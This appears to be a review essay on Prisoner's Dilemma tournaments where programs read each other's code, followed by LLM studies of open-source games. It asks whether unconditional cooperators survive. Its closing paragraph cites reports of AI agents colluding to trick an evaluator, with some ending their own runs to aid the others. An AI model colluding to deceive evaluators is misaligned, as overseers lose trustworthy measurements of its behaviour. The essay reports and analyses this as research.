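Part of the trouble was that several other entries cooperated almost indiscriminately. Seven programs cooperated with selbram's in the scored run, and five of those would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot. Only three of the five were CooperateBots. A fourth, which came last in the tournament, cooperated with DefectBot because DefectBot's code contained none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". Another entrant noticed before submitting that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but "didn't bother changing it".

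A second entrant had tested the idea first by copying strategies from the discussion into Python and running them against each other. CooperateBot ranked fairly high because many of those strategies checked how an opponent treated CooperateBot, and it lost mainly to random programs and DefectBots. The real tournament had more such programs than the discussion suggested. Another reader pointed out that people who design exploiters are unlikely to discuss them publicly.

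The tournament gives the first view some support, since the altruists scored below average and much of their loss came from programs that barely examined them. But there was no selection, and only the top scorer won the prize. Several participants complained that the prize rule changed the game, because a player who wants to come first gains from lowering other players' scores.

### Longer matches

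*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* also mentions a 2014 successor, which gave programs a built-in way to simulate each other in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. None of its 11 entries was an unconditional cooperator. The most successful entries simulated their opponents to find out which ones would punish a defection, and defected against those that would not.

The prediction-market site Manifold later hosted a larger contest, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* People submitted 62 JavaScript programs, and 42 remained after the organiser removed those that crashed or broke the rules. Each program could read and run its opponent's code. Matches lasted between 1 and 100 games, with the same payoffs as in 2013. Each program played all 42 programs, including itself, and its score was the sum of its average payoffs per game in each match.

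Two CooperateBots took the last two places, with 42.3 and 42.8 points, while DefectBot scored 57.0 and Tit for Tat scored 66.2. The calculation used for the 2013 tournament gives a similar result here.

| | 2013 tournament | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot's score | 26.1 | 42.3 |
| Defector's score | 36.2 | 57.0 |
| How often opponents cooperated with CooperateBot | 65% | 50% |
| How often they cooperated with the defector | 40% | 18% |
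| Difference | 25 points | 32 points |
| Difference CooperateBot needed | 50 points | 50 points |

Manifold's field distinguished between CooperateBot and DefectBot better than the 2013 field did, mostly by cooperating less with DefectBot. CooperateBot's deficit also depends on the payoffs. With the default payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, CooperateBot matches DefectBot's score if other programs cooperate with it just 33 percentage points more often than they do with DefectBot. The same moves on Manifold would therefore have left the two almost level under those payoffs, though the entrants might have written different programs for that game.

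The winning program, by a user called Multicore, scored 85.5 and was the only one to beat the 84 points that every program would have scored under full cooperation. Before each move, it simulated what its opponent would do in that game and in the next two if Multicore's program defected. If the opponent would cooperate at first and then retaliate twice, the program played Tit for Tat. Otherwise it defected.

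This is close to Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, which also cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation depends on its own. The winner exploited both CooperateBots and cooperated with Tit for Tat. Manifold's contest is therefore the clearest support for the third view from programs written to win, and it agrees with Danielson's own simulations, in which some cooperators exploited others. But exploiting altruists did not decide the result, because cooperating with the two CooperateBots would have lowered the winner's score by 2 points, and it finished more than 5 points ahead of the second-placed program.

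Tournament entrants can also submit strategies that a researcher's selection leaves out. CooperateBot survived in most of the eight-program populations that Duclaux and colleagues simulated, where no program both exploited it and cooperated reliably with FairBot. The winning rule on Manifold was one that does both.

### When scores decide who reproduces

The best source on several generations of selection among programs that people submitted is *The Darwin Game* (2020), a contest that the user lsusr ran on the forum LessWrong. Each program started with 100 copies, which met at random and could read each other's code. A program's share of the points scored in one round became its share of the population in the next.

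The game was a bargaining variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma. On each turn, both players named a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each player earned the number they had named. Otherwise, both earned nothing. Two cooperators could take turns naming 2 and 3 and average 2.5 each.

The closest program to a CooperateBot was one lsusr added that always played 2, which let its opponent take 3 every time. It died out in round 28 of a 1,208-round run. More generous programs died out sooner, the one that always played 1 in round 6 and the one that always played 0 in round 2. But the programs that always played 3, 4 or 5 had also died out by round 8. In another run, *The Mutant Game*, the program that always played 2 lasted until round 31.

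It outlived the aggressive programs because giving way was often in its own interest. Against an opponent that insists on 3, playing 2 earns 2 and playing 3 earns nothing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a defector always earns less than defecting. Multicore, who had also entered this contest, remarked during an unofficial run of *The Darwin Game* that giving way unconditionally beat almost everything early on, while there were many attackers, but expected the program to be destroyed once the attackers were gone. The contest's outcome therefore fits the first view, but we should not expect an altruist in a true Prisoner's Dilemma to start as well.

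Multicore planned to exploit simple programs early, because programs automatically got the full 5 points between them when they met their own copies, so an early lead would keep growing. Multicore's program did win, but its simulations contributed less than planned. To avoid malicious code, it simulated only programs with at most two opening parentheses in their text. Only two qualified, and Multicore had persuaded other people to submit both. For the rest of the match, those two played 2 against any opponent that opened with 2 twice, and 3 against everyone else.

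MeasureBot, which led for the first 20 rounds, exploited altruists without reading their code. If an opponent had played the same low number three times in a row, MeasureBot predicted the same number again and claimed the rest.

MeasureBot also turned a rival, AbstractSpyTreeBot, into an unconditional cooperator. AbstractSpyTreeBot ran its opponents' code to predict their moves. When it ran MeasureBot's code, that code replaced AbstractSpyTreeBot's decision procedure with one that always played 0, which let MeasureBot take all 5 points on every turn. A program can therefore become an unconditional cooperator through an opponent's attack as well as through its author's choice or mistake.

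An entry's name did not reliably show whether it was an altruist. The runner-up, "CooperateBot [Insub]", started with 2 but adjusted to its opponent's moves. "CooperateBot [Larks]" never played less than 3. In the comments on *The Darwin Game*, Larks explained that the name was in the spirit of a DefectBot and might also fool anyone who searched an opponent's code for the word.

### Programs that language models write

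*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests whether language models can read and write such programs. Its benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model reads a program's code and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. TitForTatBot checks nearly the same thing about its opponents.

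OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct when the programs' names were hidden. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string lowered its score only to 84%. Models did worse on programs that use random numbers, which also caused problems for the 2013 entrants.

An accuracy of 88% would be more than enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If a reader misjudged 12% of cooperators and 12% of defectors, and cooperated with those it judged to be cooperators, a − b would be 0.76. But SPARC doesn't show whether models can identify altruists to exploit. Tit for Tat and CooperateBot both cooperate in all ten rounds, so they have the same correct answer. An exploiter would need to know how a program responds to defection.

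For the second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the open-weight model Kimi-K2 write programs against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent wrote a program after seeing the other's previous one, and the two programs then played ten rounds. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff, and others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone. A third group could deceive whenever it helped. The researchers didn't tell any agent to maximise the joint payoff or to cooperate unconditionally.

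The agents with cooperative instructions did not behave like CooperateBot. When another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs' tactics, the most common one in the cooperative agents' programs was defence against the opponent's last program. The other two groups still exploited the cooperative agents moderately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler from stage to stage and settled on variants of Tit for Tat. They also read less of their opponents' code while playing, since the agents had already studied it before writing their programs.

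GPT-4o's categories covered tactics such as countermeasures and feints, so they don't show how many programs cooperated unconditionally. Any that did probably did not last, because an agent could see that its opponent had exploited its program and write a different one for the next stage. Such rewriting can eliminate CooperateBot even without selection between programs.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation, starting with equal numbers of the three kinds of agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over from every starting point. The Prisoner's Dilemma result fits the second view's account of conditional cooperators. It provides little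 evidence about altruists, because the equation tracks the shares of sets of instructions, and each set produced many different programs.

In most related work on language models, players don't read each other's code. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis and colleagues asked models for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies, turned these into Python programs, and had them play 1,000-round matches. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends the study to newer models and reports a lasting bias towards cooperation as its main result. Cooperative strategies usually came to dominate when the population started balanced. But a strategy from a model told to be cooperative may still retaliate, so this isn't evidence that unconditional cooperators survive.

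*CoopEval* (2026) studies other ways to sustain cooperation between models, such as mediators and contracts, and lists program games among the mechanisms studied elsewhere. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* reports a finding from this line of work that models with stronger reasoning defect more readily in one-shot games. If that also holds for the programs they write, stronger reasoners should submit fewer CooperateBots.

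Some AI agents have nevertheless made sacrifices for others outside such games. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports from 2026 in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for the rest. This looks like altruism if each agent's payoff is its own success, but if the agents all wanted the group to succeed, the sacrifice served their own goal and they were not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.
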